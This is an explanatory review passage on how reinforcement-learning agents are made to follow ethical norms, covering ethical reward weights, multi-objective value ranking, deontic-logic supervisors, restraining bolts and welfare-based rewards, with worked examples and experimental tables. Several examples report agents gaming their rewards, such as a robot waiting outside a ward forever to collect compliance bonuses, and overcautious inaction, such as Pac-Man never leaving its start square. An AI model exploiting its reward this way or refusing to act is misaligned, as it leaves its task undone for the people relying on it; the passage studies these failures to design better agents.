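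Larger ethical rewards need a smaller weight. The workshop paper uses the same game with ethical rewards of 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, so the agent's policy switches at weights of 0.52 and 0.7, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71. The 2022 article still gives this weight in its description of the training run, although the rewards are now 1 and −1. With those rewards, the first switch comes at 5.2, so anyone who used a weight of 0.71 would get an agent that follows the unethical policy, the opposite of what the article describes.

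The required weight depends on the discount factor as well as on the units of the rewards. In the civility game, much of the weight of 7 comes from discounting, which reduces the praise for binning to a quarter of its value by the time the learner reaches the bin. Without discounting, the same three routes would need a weight of only about 1.3.

Rare harms also require a larger weight. If a shortcut gains 2 points and has a 1% chance of breaking a norm, the expected penalty is 0.01, so the agent will avoid the shortcut only if the weight exceeds 200. A designer who overlooks one such shortcut will set the weight too low. A weight of 7 is therefore the point at which misconduct stops increasing the agent's expected total reward in one particular task. It doesn't mean that the agent cares seven times as much about civility as about getting to work.

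### Rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, a standard way to add rewards in reinforcement learning without distorting the task, cannot make the ethical reward outweigh the agent's own. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole episode these extra rewards cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so they cannot change which behavior earns the agent the most reward.

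Suppose the designer of the hospital robot gives the corridor full of patients a potential of −5 and every other place 0. With γ = 0.9, the robot loses 4.5 points when it enters the corridor. It gains 5 when it leaves, which is worth 4.5 when discounted back to the dock, so the two cancel. The short route is still worth 9 and the long one 8.1, and the robot pushes the patients aside as before.

This makes potential-based shaping a safe way to speed up learning, because it can guide the agent without changing which policy is optimal. But when the optimal policy is unethical, the designer needs to change which policy is optimal. The ethical reward can do this because its penalties do not cancel, so a robot that loses points for pushing someone does not regain them later in the trip.

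### Several agents and ranked values

The group extended the method to several learning agents in 2023, using a simulation called the Ethical Gathering Game, where the moral value is beneficence. Each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the designer has to aim for an equilibrium, a set of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own. More recent work in the same game gives the ethical objective strict priority instead of a weight. Each agent learns independently and pursues its own reward only as far as the ethical objective allows.

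Other work gives a single agent several moral values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) ranks these values strictly and includes the agent's own task among them as the value of achievement. In its example, an agent chooses once among four actions. One scores 8, 4 and 3 on three values in order of importance, and another scores 8, 1 and −2. The other two score only 2 and −1 on the most important value, so the agent rejects them. The first two tie at 8, so the agent chooses the first, which scores higher on the second value.

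They prove that in any finite task a weighted sum can reproduce such a ranking. The designer starts with the two lowest values and gives the higher one a large enough weight to dominate. The designer then treats their weighted sum as a single reward and repeats the step with the next value up. In the example, weights of 100, 10 and 1 work, as do 4, 3 and 1. The algorithm finds small weights by fixing the weight of achievement at 1 and minimising the total reward that the ethical policy receives, while requiring that policy to beat every other policy on the hull.

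The main demonstration is a simulated car that must reach its destination without hitting pedestrians (safety) or driving over bumpy ground (comfort). Hitting a pedestrian loses 10 safety points, and driving over bumpy ground loses 10 comfort points. Arriving earns 14 achievement points, and every other move loses 1. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement. The hull contains 14 policies. A car that pursues only its own goal earns 10 for achievement but scores −20 on one of the moral values and −7.5 on the other. The ethical policy earns 6 for achievement and scores 0 on both moral values, so the car gives up 4 achievement points to avoid all the harm. A Q-learning agent learned this policy with weights of 1 for achievement and 0.75 and 0.55 for the two moral values.

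Since the ethical policy scores 0 on safety and comfort, its total reward is 6 whatever their weights are, so minimising that total cannot identify the smallest weights. One policy achieves the best possible score on both values, so the example does not show what happens when they conflict, and swapping them in the ranking would not change the car's behaviour. In the 2026 article, which again uses a vehicle with these three values, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the ethical behaviour does depend on the order of the values.

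The method quickly becomes expensive. In the 2023 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured this with WalkRoom, a generator of artificial grid worlds in which each dimension of the grid stands for one value. With seven positions along each dimension, computing the hull took the following times on a 12-core computer:

| Values | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
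| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra value multiplies the number of states by 7, but adding the last one multiplies the time by about 25. Almost all the worlds with more than seven values took over ten hours. The other two steps took less than a hundredth of a second on average, so if the designer changes the ranking, the new weights are available almost at once, though the agent still has to be retrained with them.

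### Priority, constraints and non-linear combination

A designer who wants morality to come first can also build that priority into the learning method instead of using weights. The agent first learns the ethical values and discards every action that is not ethically best. It then learns its task using only the remaining actions. In a small task with exact values, this *strict priority* produces the same ethical-optimal policy as a sufficiently large weight, and multiplying the individual reward by ten does not change the policy.

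Learned values are estimates, so two morally equal actions will rarely have exactly the same estimated value, and an agent that treats every tiny difference as decisive will hardly ever consider its task. Designers therefore often let the agent move on to the next objective once the current one reaches a threshold, although this means that someone again has to choose a number. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this approach for self-driving cars and allows each objective its own discount factor.

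Another option is a *constraint*, where the agent maximises its individual reward while keeping the expected total of some quantity, such as broken norms, below a limit. A limit is easier to explain to the public than a weight, and it keeps its meaning when the individual reward changes scale. But it usually applies to an average, so a limit above zero permits some breaches. If no policy can meet the limit, the problem has no solution, whereas strict priority would still pick the policy with the fewest penalties.

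Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constraints cannot express an order of importance between objectives. This is true of a single constrained problem with several limits, which treats all the limits alike, but the objection is weaker when there is only one moral value. The ethical-optimal policy is by definition the one with the most individual reward among those that reach the best ethical score, so the designer can find it by first working out that score and then maximizing individual reward with the score as the limit.

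Weighted sums can also exclude a balanced policy, which matters when no value should come first. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. With equal weights, the balanced policy scores 8 and the others 10, and with unequal weights one of the others scores even more. No weighted sum will select the balanced policy, although many people would prefer it. A non-linear rule, such as maximising the lower of the two scores, can select it, because the balanced policy then gets 4 and the others 0.

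Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, say that non-linear rules can represent more accurately what people want, but complicate the algorithms. A weighted sum gives the same result whether the agent applies it after each move or to the final totals, which is why ordinary methods work with it. A non-linear rule must apply to the totals. Suppose the rule takes the lower of two scores, and one move earns (1, 0) and the next earns (0, 1). The result is 0 for each move, but 1 for the two together. An agent with such a rule may therefore need to remember what it has already earned to choose well.

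The designer can also postpone the choice. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proposed this in 2025 for organisations such as fire departments. The algorithm computes every Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on every value and better on one. The organisation's decision-makers then pick from the list, which would include the balanced policy. Vamplew and colleagues add that people whose priorities change later can switch to another policy on the list without retraining. But they note that most of these algorithms are efficient for only a few objectives, and that most research considers two to four. A well-known psychological theory of basic human values lists ten values, one more than the largest number of objectives in the WalkRoom experiments.

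### Objections to a fixed ranking

Knoks and Slavkovik objected to ranked values because the order never changes, whereas the importance of a moral consideration usually depends on the situation. The four-action example supports their objection. If the action that scored 8, 1 and −2 had scored 8.1 on the most important value, it would have won, despite doing much worse on the other two. To get the same result with weights of 3 and 1 for the lower values, the designer would have to raise the top weight from 4 to more than 140. Few people would give up an unlimited amount of comfort to avoid a negligible risk. A car that strictly put safety first would never drive if driving always carried some risk. The simulated car avoids this problem only because it can reach its destination without any risk.

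A defender could reply that the scores depend on the state, so the designer can use them to account for context. A trivial promise could score 0 on the value of promise-keeping, so that lower-ranked values would determine the choice. This works for trivial cases, and thresholds have a similar effect. But when both considerations are serious, the higher value takes priority regardless of how much is at stake under the lower one. The designer would have to decide each such case in advance and adjust the scores to give the right answer, so the ranking would no longer determine the outcome.

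Changing the ranking over time does not solve this either. In *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) trained an agent to control a simplified road junction while the drivers' priorities changed. The agent adapted to those changes and did better overall on speeds, stops and waiting times. This helps when people change their minds, but Knoks and Slavkovik are concerned with cases where someone has not changed their mind and still rightly puts a promise first on one occasion and another person's welfare first on another.

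Knoks and Slavkovik's second objection is that the ranking of achievement permits wrongdoing. In the 2023 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that the end does not justify the means and that achievement should rank below higher ethical standards, such as doing no harm. But their definition requires only that at least one value rank above achievement. If the order is safety, achievement, honesty, and priority is strict, the agent will tell any number of lies, however serious, to finish its task one move sooner, as long as nobody gets hurt. The objection is therefore right about strict priority. A weighted sum with modest weights would at least make the agent stop when the lies became serious enough. The same order may be harmless if the value below achievement is only comfort.

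Designers can avoid this by ranking achievement last, as the car example does. But an ethical policy must earn as much praise as possible, so the agent then has to perform every good deed available before its task counts. If rubbish kept appearing on the path, the learner in the civility game might never get to work. The task itself can also matter morally, as when a hospital robot delivers medicine late because it stops for every good deed.

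A better arrangement would split the ethical reward into its two parts, ranking the penalties for broken norms above achievement and the praise below it. In the civility game, the learner would then never hit anyone and would use the bin only when doing so did not delay it. This matches the ordinary view that going beyond duty is optional, though it gives up the requirement that the agent always act in the most praiseworthy way.

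## How are conditional, conflicting and already broken rules enforced?

The code in the Public Civility Game has one norm, which forbids one action. Most laws and customs are harder to turn into a table of penalties, because whether an action breaks them depends on a condition, an exception, a deadline or something that went wrong earlier. Logicians have studied such rules for decades in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Since about 2021, a group at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) has been bringing tools from deontic logic into reinforcement learning.

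### Rules that depend on the situation

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses an example from traffic law in which a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply both rules, a program needs a further rule that turning right counts as proceeding, because otherwise the permission would not be an exception to the prohibition. It also needs a definition of "safe", such as one that classes moving within a metre of another object as unsafe. A person fills these gaps without noticing, but a designer writing a penalty table has to work out the result for every combination of light, turn and obstacle.

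Household customs are no simpler. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a care robot that reminds someone to take medicine, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. Breakfast should follow the shower on most days, and the medicine should follow breakfast every day except fasting days. The robot is also allowed to let the person linger over coffee. If the robot is rewarded for finishing quickly, it has an incentive to ignore these customs.

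Deadlines cause a different problem, because no single action breaks the rule. A merchant who must visit the market before sunset breaks the rule at sunset if he has not visited that day, whatever he is doing at the time. A penalty that depends on the present state and action can capture this only if the state records whether he has visited.

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that applies only once another duty has been broken. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article about the Vienna group's work, gives an example with two rules for a self-driving car. The car must always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more space in front. If a program treats the two rules as a single requirement to be met in full, the car fails as soon as the vehicle behind comes within 10 metres.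 It then counts as having failed whether or not it slows down, although this is when the second rule matters.

### Checking actions with a theorem prover

In 2021 Neufeld and three colleagues introduced the *normative supervisor*, a program that runs beside the learning agent and checks its options before each move. It translates the current state into a list of facts, adds the norms as logical rules, and passes both to a theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from them. The supervisor then removes every forbidden action, and the agent picks the best remaining one. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor scores each action by how much of the norm set it violates and offers the agent the one that violates the least.

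The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, where a conclusion normally follows from its conditions but a stronger rule or an exception can defeat it. In the red-light example, the ban on proceeding holds unless the permission to turn right blocks it. The logic also allows "counts as" rules, which let a designer state a norm in general terms. In one Pac-Man test, the only duty was to be benevolent. Under the other rules, eating a person is not benevolent, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving onto a frightened ghost counts as eating it. The prover used these rules to work out which moves were forbidden.

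However, the supervisor cannot look ahead. Neufeld compares it to a car that detects that a road is private only when it gets there, and then has to turn back. If the car had this information at the start, it would have taken another route. The hospital robot with a filter added after training had the same problem in its corridor.

*Norm-guided learning*, which Neufeld proposed in the 2022 paper, uses the same prover during training. The agent may take any action, but it loses a point whenever the prover can show that the action was forbidden. These points form a second reward, which the agent combines with its task reward through a weighted sum or by giving the norms strict priority. Neufeld tested this in a small Pac-Man maze, five squares by three, with one ghost and 11 food pellets. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more:

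| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the ghost-eating but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that the supervisor kept interrupting. Norm-guided learning alone preserved the score, but the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With both, the agent won the most games, had the highest score and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games. That was an accident, as Pac-Man collided with the ghost at the moment of eating the pellet that makes ghosts edible. Neufeld (2023) also concludes, in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a dissertation covering a wider range of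 games and codes, that both techniques work but have flaws, and that they work best together.

Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as ethical, since doubling it doubles every policy's total and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In a weighted sum, however, a smaller penalty still requires a larger ethical weight. Strict priority avoids having to choose a weight, but in a larger maze with two ghosts it led Pac-Man to stay at its starting position for the whole game, because any move carried some risk of a breach.

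Norm-guided learning cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that apply when another duty is broken. Suppose a robot ought to return a borrowed key and, if it does not, ought to tell the owner. It can do only one thing at a time: return the key, tell the owner or carry on with its work. The duty to return the key therefore forbids the other two actions, and this prohibition overrides the duty to tell the owner. Telling the owner and carrying on each lose the robot one point, so it has no reason to prefer telling.

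Conflicts between norms are also a problem. If a stronger rule defeats a weaker one, an agent that follows the stronger rule is not penalized for breaking the weaker one. Neufeld thinks this is right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. It seems wrong when the agent's own earlier choices created the conflict, because the agent has no incentive to avoid such situations.

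### Restraining bolts and the robot that waits

To build a *restraining bolt*, a designer writes each rule as a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and attaches a separate reward for satisfying it. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the technique in 2019 for safe reinforcement learning and named it after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

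A program converts each formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state as events occur. The automaton for the merchant's deadline only needs to track whether the duty is pending, fulfilled or broken. The learner includes the automaton's state in its own, which gives it the memory the rule requires, so ordinary Q-learning works again. The robot from the first section could keep a promise made this morning in the same way. Giving each rule its own reward also handles contrary-to-duty obligations, because an agent that has lost the reward for one rule can still earn the reward for the next.

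This design has a flaw when rules are conditional. In logic, "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is true whenever there are no pedestrians. A car that receives a bonus for satisfying the rule therefore receives it on an empty road, and receives more the longer it stays there.

A small example shows why a designer may be unable to fix this by changing the bonus. A hospital robot is one move from the ward. It can enter by a clear door and earn 5 points, or push past a patient at a more convenient door and earn 6. Either way, the run ends. The rule is not to push a patient who is in the way, and the robot receives a bonus r after every move that does not break it. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot's options are worth:

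- Clear door: 5 + r
- Pushing past the patient: 6
- Waiting outside forever: r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 10r

Waiting beats the clear door when 10r > 5 + r, or r is above about 0.56, but the clear door beats pushing only when r is above 1. So no value of r makes the robot use the clear door. With r = 0.5 it pushes the patient, and with r = 0.8 it waits forever.

A penalty for breaking the rule solves the problem. If the agent loses 1.5 points for pushing and there is no bonus, the clear door is worth 5 points, pushing is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 0. Any penalty above 1 point works, because an agent cannot earn points by repeatedly avoiding a penalty.

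In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found that agents in their experiments got stuck in cycles like this, and they worked through an example with a travelling merchant. The merchant earns 50 points for each piece of wood or ore it gathers and 100 for each one it delivers to the market, but a rule forbids cutting wood. When bandits attack, it can fight its way out or keep trying to run, which always fails in this version of the game. It can stall this way for 15 attempts before its injuries end the run and it loses 50 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus must be above 103.1 to stop the merchant cutting wood and below 60.0 to stop it stalling.

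A different discount factor sometimes helps. At 0.8, waiting outside the ward forever is worth only 5r, so with a bonus between 1 and 1.25 the robot goes through the clear door. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's main task.

### Punishing violations

The 2024 paper therefore turns the technique round. A *normative restraining bolt* describes how each norm can be broken and attaches a penalty to that. The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed treating an obligation as a rule whose breach necessarily brings a sanction. For a duty to do α whenever β holds, the formula for a violation is

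◇(β ∧ ¬α)

where ◇ means "at some point", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A duty to achieve something by a deadline has a formula that becomes true if the deadline arrives first. For a duty to keep something up until a deadline, the formula becomes true if there is a lapse before then.

Once a formula of the "at some point" kind becomes true, it stays true, so the agent would keep being penalized for its first violation whatever it did next. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation, so that the agent is penalized only for new violations. They also represent an exception as a reward that exactly cancels the penalty when the exception applies.

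They tested three codes in the merchant game, each with 5,000 training episodes and penalties set by trial and error:

- The first code told the merchant to avoid dangerous areas (5 points for each breach) and to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it there (120 points). They forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. When it later had a choice, it avoided a second area, although the route through it offered more resources.
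- The second code banned cutting wood unless the merchant had none, with a penalty of 100 and a matching reward for the exception. The merchant cut wood exactly once.
- The third required a visit to the market before sunset, with a penalty of 50. The merchant took a shorter and less profitable route.

The sizes of these penalties do not reflect how serious each breach is. Handing over the goods is the fallback duty, yet the penalty for failing to do so is 24 times the penalty for entering the dangerous area. Handing them over means losing the whole cargo, so only a large penalty makes obedience worthwhile.

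### Ranked norms with calculated penalties

Setting penalties by trial and error becomes difficult when norms conflict, because changing one penalty can alter how the agent treats the other norms. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, IJCAI 2025) calculates the penalties instead. Its *ordered normative restraining bolts* use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), with each norm as a separate objective. The designer only ranks the norms, and a program finds the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking, using the convex hull as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did for ethical weights.

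If the norms never conflict, an agent that learns an optimal policy under these penalties minimises the discounted count of violations for every norm. If they do conflict, it minimises violations in order of the norms' rank. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists.

However, the count is discounted, so later violations matter less than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven moves from now count as 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, slightly less than one violation now. An agent that minimises this count may prefer the two later violations, which few people would accept if the norm protects someone from injury.

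In the main test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the first dangerous area to meet its deadline and then avoided a second one, despite the resources there. The program set the penalty at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant also earns money by going to the market, which already gives it much of the incentive it needs.

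For the code about bandits, the calculated penalties were 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half of the 5 and 120 found by hand. The calculation takes a lot of time and memory, though, because each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Finding two penalties for the conflict between the deadline and the danger took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

Separate objectives also let a norm be suspended or brought back without training from scratch. The agent keeps a table of values for each norm and, when choosing an action, ignores the tables for norms not in force. In one test, the exception to the ban on cutting wood took effect only after 15 moves. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second, and left the trees alone from then on.

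This only approximates retraining, because the remaining tables hold values learned while the agent followed the old code. For example, if a ban on using a bridge no longer applies, the table for the agent's task may still hold a value for the far bank that was learned when the agent would never cross back. If the values are exact, choosing actions from the old tables does at least as well under the new code as keeping the old policy, but it may miss the best policy.

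### Neural networks and the parked car

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extends normative restraining bolts to neural networks, which can handle tasks too large for a table. It also drops the strict ranking. Under that ranking, a self-driving car would never leave the garage if every trip carried some risk of a collision, just as Pac-Man stayed at its starting position.

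Their alternative lets a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight deterioration on a higher-ranked one. The designer defines a score that gives each norm more weight than the one ranked below it, 10 times as much in the main experiments. A search program then tries 100 combinations of penalties and picks the one whose trained agents score best. Raising the factor to approach a strict ranking reduced violations of the higher-ranked norm only marginally and considerably increased violations of the lower-ranked one.

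The test was a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and norms designed to collide. One forbids eating ghosts. Another obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. A third is a contrary-to-duty obligation to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. These are the results for one of their two learning methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly:

| Norms in force | Games with the deadline missed | Ghosts eaten against the ban, per game | Games won |
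|---|---|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | 73% | 3.64 | 85% |
| Ban on eating ghosts | – | 0.005 | 89% |
| Deadline for eating a ghost | 5.6% | – | 83% |
| Both | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% |
| Both, plus the duty to stop | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90% |

When both norms apply, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost per game, and the trained agents came close. They also almost always stopped for a turn afterwards. But with the same penalties for the ban and the deadline, the other learning method, a deep Q-network, won only 18% of games and missed the deadline in 41%. Agents that learned from images of the game obeyed the ban but did not learn to handle the conflict. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and being penalised for it.

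They also compare their agents with two recent methods that use a planner. *Policy fixes* change as few of a trained agent's decisions as possible to make it comply, and OFTEN-DEEPRL builds such corrections into the neural network's policy. Under the ban on eating ghosts, policy fixes left 0.19 violations per game and OFTEN-DEEPRL left 0.06, compared with 0.005 for PPO with restraining bolts. Average scores were similar. When the code permitted eating blue ghosts, PPO had slightly fewer violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL (0.024 against 0.03) but a lower score (963 against 1,139), partly because it made little use of the permission. The agents with restraining bolts also had more training data, while the planners needed an abstract model of the game and could only handle duties to maintain a condition.

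### Filtering actions or changing rewards

An agent that learns from penalties, like the learner in the civility game, has to break rules to find out which penalties follow. Training in the 2026 Pac-Man experiments ran for up to 20 million moves. The supervisor needs no training, so a designer can switch it on before the agent's first move. If the rules and the description of the state are correct, then on each move it prevents every violation that the agent can still avoid. It cannot keep the agent from reaching a situation where every option breaks a rule, as when Pac-Man is trapped between two frightened ghosts.

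Filters also adapt more easily to a new code. In the larger maze of the 2022 paper, Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. An agent trained only on the game's points, with the supervisor checking its moves, ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The norm-guided agent trained under the new code ate hardly any ghosts. Its description of the game counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour, so it could not learn a rule that depended on colour. When Neufeld added the colours and retrained it, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game, but also 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

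Restraining bolts and filters also differ in their guarantees. The theorems about restraining bolts apply to an agent that has found an optimal policy, whereas a filter restricts an agent however well it has learned. A correct penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent that learned badly will comply. The deep Q-network that won 18% of its games had penalties that worked well for another learner.

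Makarova and Abbas combine the two approaches by filtering actions while the policy is being improved. Their norms are statements about probability, such as "with a probability of at least 85%, reach the goal without entering the hazard first". The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm, then goes through the states one at a time, switching to a more rewarding action only if the probability stays high enough. Its calculations use a known model of the environment, so the agent does not have to break the norm to learn it. In the logic they use, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds under its best actions. Each norm therefore implies a second, ethical reward, which nobody has to specify or weigh against the task reward.

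The drawback is that the policy may be only locally optimal, meaning that no single permitted change would improve it but a combination might. In a test problem with four states, the algorithm found the best policy for both norms tried. In one with six states, it stopped at an inferior policy each time. Random changes helped it escape, but for the harder norm at most 42 of 100 runs reached the best policy.

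The claim that every policy along the way satisfies the norm also seems doubtful, because the algorithm as published checks each state separately. Suppose the norm requires a robot to reach its charger with a probability of at least 50%. From its starting state, the robot has an even chance of reaching a junction or getting stuck. Under its current policy, it always reaches the charger from the junction, but a more rewarding action there succeeds only half the time. That action meets the 50% requirement at the junction, but it reduces the chance of success from the starting state to 25%. A safe version would have to recalculate the probability from the starting state before accepting each change.

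All of these methods, whether they filter actions or change rewards, also assume that the agent has correct information about each state, such as whether a pedestrian is at the crossing. In a game, the program can read this from its own data. A car would have to recognise the pedestrian from camera images, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that recognition errors would lead to undeserved penalties and missed violations. The same errors would cause a supervisor to block some lawful actions and allow some unlawful ones.

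## How can the welfare of others count in the agent's own evaluation?

A norm against pushing patients does not stop the hospital robot from blocking a doorway or leaving with the only key to the medicine cabinet. Some researchers therefore make other people's outcomes part of the agent's reward, so that any action that leaves others worse off lowers its score. The designer then has to assign a number to how well everyone else is doing, instead of listing forbidden actions.

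The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about self-interest and the common good, shows how such rewards work. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent defects, because it then gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had cooperated.

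### A share of the other's payoff

The simplest proposal adds a share w of the other's payoff to the agent's own:

R = r_own + w × r_other

Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so the agent cooperates if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so the agent cooperates if w is above 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning better whatever the other player does, once w exceeds 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators, because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's by 2 and raises the other's by 3.

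In a larger group, the agent can receive a share of the others' average reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested this in Clean Up, a game where agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. Five agents with this reward produced 1,530 apples, more than under any other scheme tested, but the poorest agent got none. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Because the shared reward depends only on the others' average, it stays the same however the apples are divided among them.

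A shared reward is also hard to learn from. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) argues that agents trained on the group's total reward are rewarded for things they did not cause, and that this problem gets worse as the group grows.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues use a formula from behavioural economics that penalises differences between agents:

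U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all agents j other than i. The coefficient α sets the penalty for being behind the others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they call guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0, so guilt lowers the value of defecting to 5 − 5β. If β is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 points for cooperating, and mutual cooperation is stable, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. Mutual defection is also stable. Both players get 1 point, so neither feels guilt, and a player who switched to cooperating would get 0 points and lose a further 5α to envy.

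A norm against defecting on a cooperator has the same effect. With a penalty p, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − p, so the agent cooperates with cooperators if p is above 2 but still defects on defectors. No share w can produce this behaviour, because w would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/4.

In a longer game, two agents rarely earn points at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that give older rewards less weight. At each step, they multiply an agent's total by a fixed factor and add its new reward. If the factor is 0.9, eating one apple while the others eat none brings a total penalty of β × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10β, before discounting. This may be why they got good results with a β of only 0.05, alongside an α of 5.

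Hughes and colleagues tried guilt and envy separately in two games. In their version of Clean Up, two agents in each group of five guilty agents came to do large amounts of cleaning, and the group collected far more than selfish learners did. Envy did not help in that game. In Harvest, where apples regrow only if agents leave some uneaten, guilt helped a little and envy much more. One envious agent in a group of five was enough, because it fined those that ate too much, though the fines wasted a great deal of what the group gained. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal. They conclude that these penalties work as an early warning of harm that would otherwise show up too late for the agent to learn from.

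Mohamed and colleagues found that the comparison can also mislead. In Clean Up, the running totals make a cleaner look badly off just before its work produces apples for it to eat. Under a strong guilt penalty, their agents stopped eating altogether. When the comparison used each agent's own estimates of how the others were doing and included expected future earnings, each of the five agents ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Together they produced about 12% fewer apples than the group with the shared reward. Envy also led to poor results in a seven-agent version of Harvest. Agents that could see the others' true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total was −1,935.

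### Swapping places

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' running totals, but a robot has no access to a patient's reward. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, estimate it from the robot's own experience, in the spirit of the golden rule. After each move, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and the other have swapped places, and calculates what that state would be worth to the agent. It then trains a second value function, Q_emp, towards this target:

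k [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ] + (1 − k) γ max Q(s_swap, a′)

Q is the agent's ordinary value function, s_swap is the imaginary state, and k is a selfishness weight. With k = 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. When k is lower, a move also loses value if it leaves the other in a position to which the agent would assign a low value for itself.

In Bussmann and colleagues' first test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot gets a point for every step it stays in working order, up to 500. When the two collide, the one above or to the right harms the other, and a harmed cat leaves the room. Because the cat is the only danger in the room, a selfish robot has an incentive to harm it. At lower values of k, the robot harmed the cat less often. It took longer to learn, but eventually survived without doing harm.

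In the second test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first was worth 1 point to its collector, the second 0.9, and so on. The robot left more batteries for the human as k fell, and the division was most equal at k = 0.5. At k = 0.25, the robot took fewer than the human.

Like the task table in the hospital example, Q gives the value of an action if the agent acts only for itself afterwards. Q_emp may therefore be inaccurate for a plan that helps the other only if the agent stays considerate for several moves.

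### What others can still achieve

Some harms appear only after the agent has finished. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add a reward for the situation the agent leaves behind. On its last move, the agent receives

c₁ r + γ c₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

and on every other move only c₁ r. Each V is a possible value function for whoever acts next, which gives the total reward they can expect from the final state s′, and P(V) is its probability. The designer sets the "caring coefficients", c₁ for the agent's own reward and c₂ for everyone else's.

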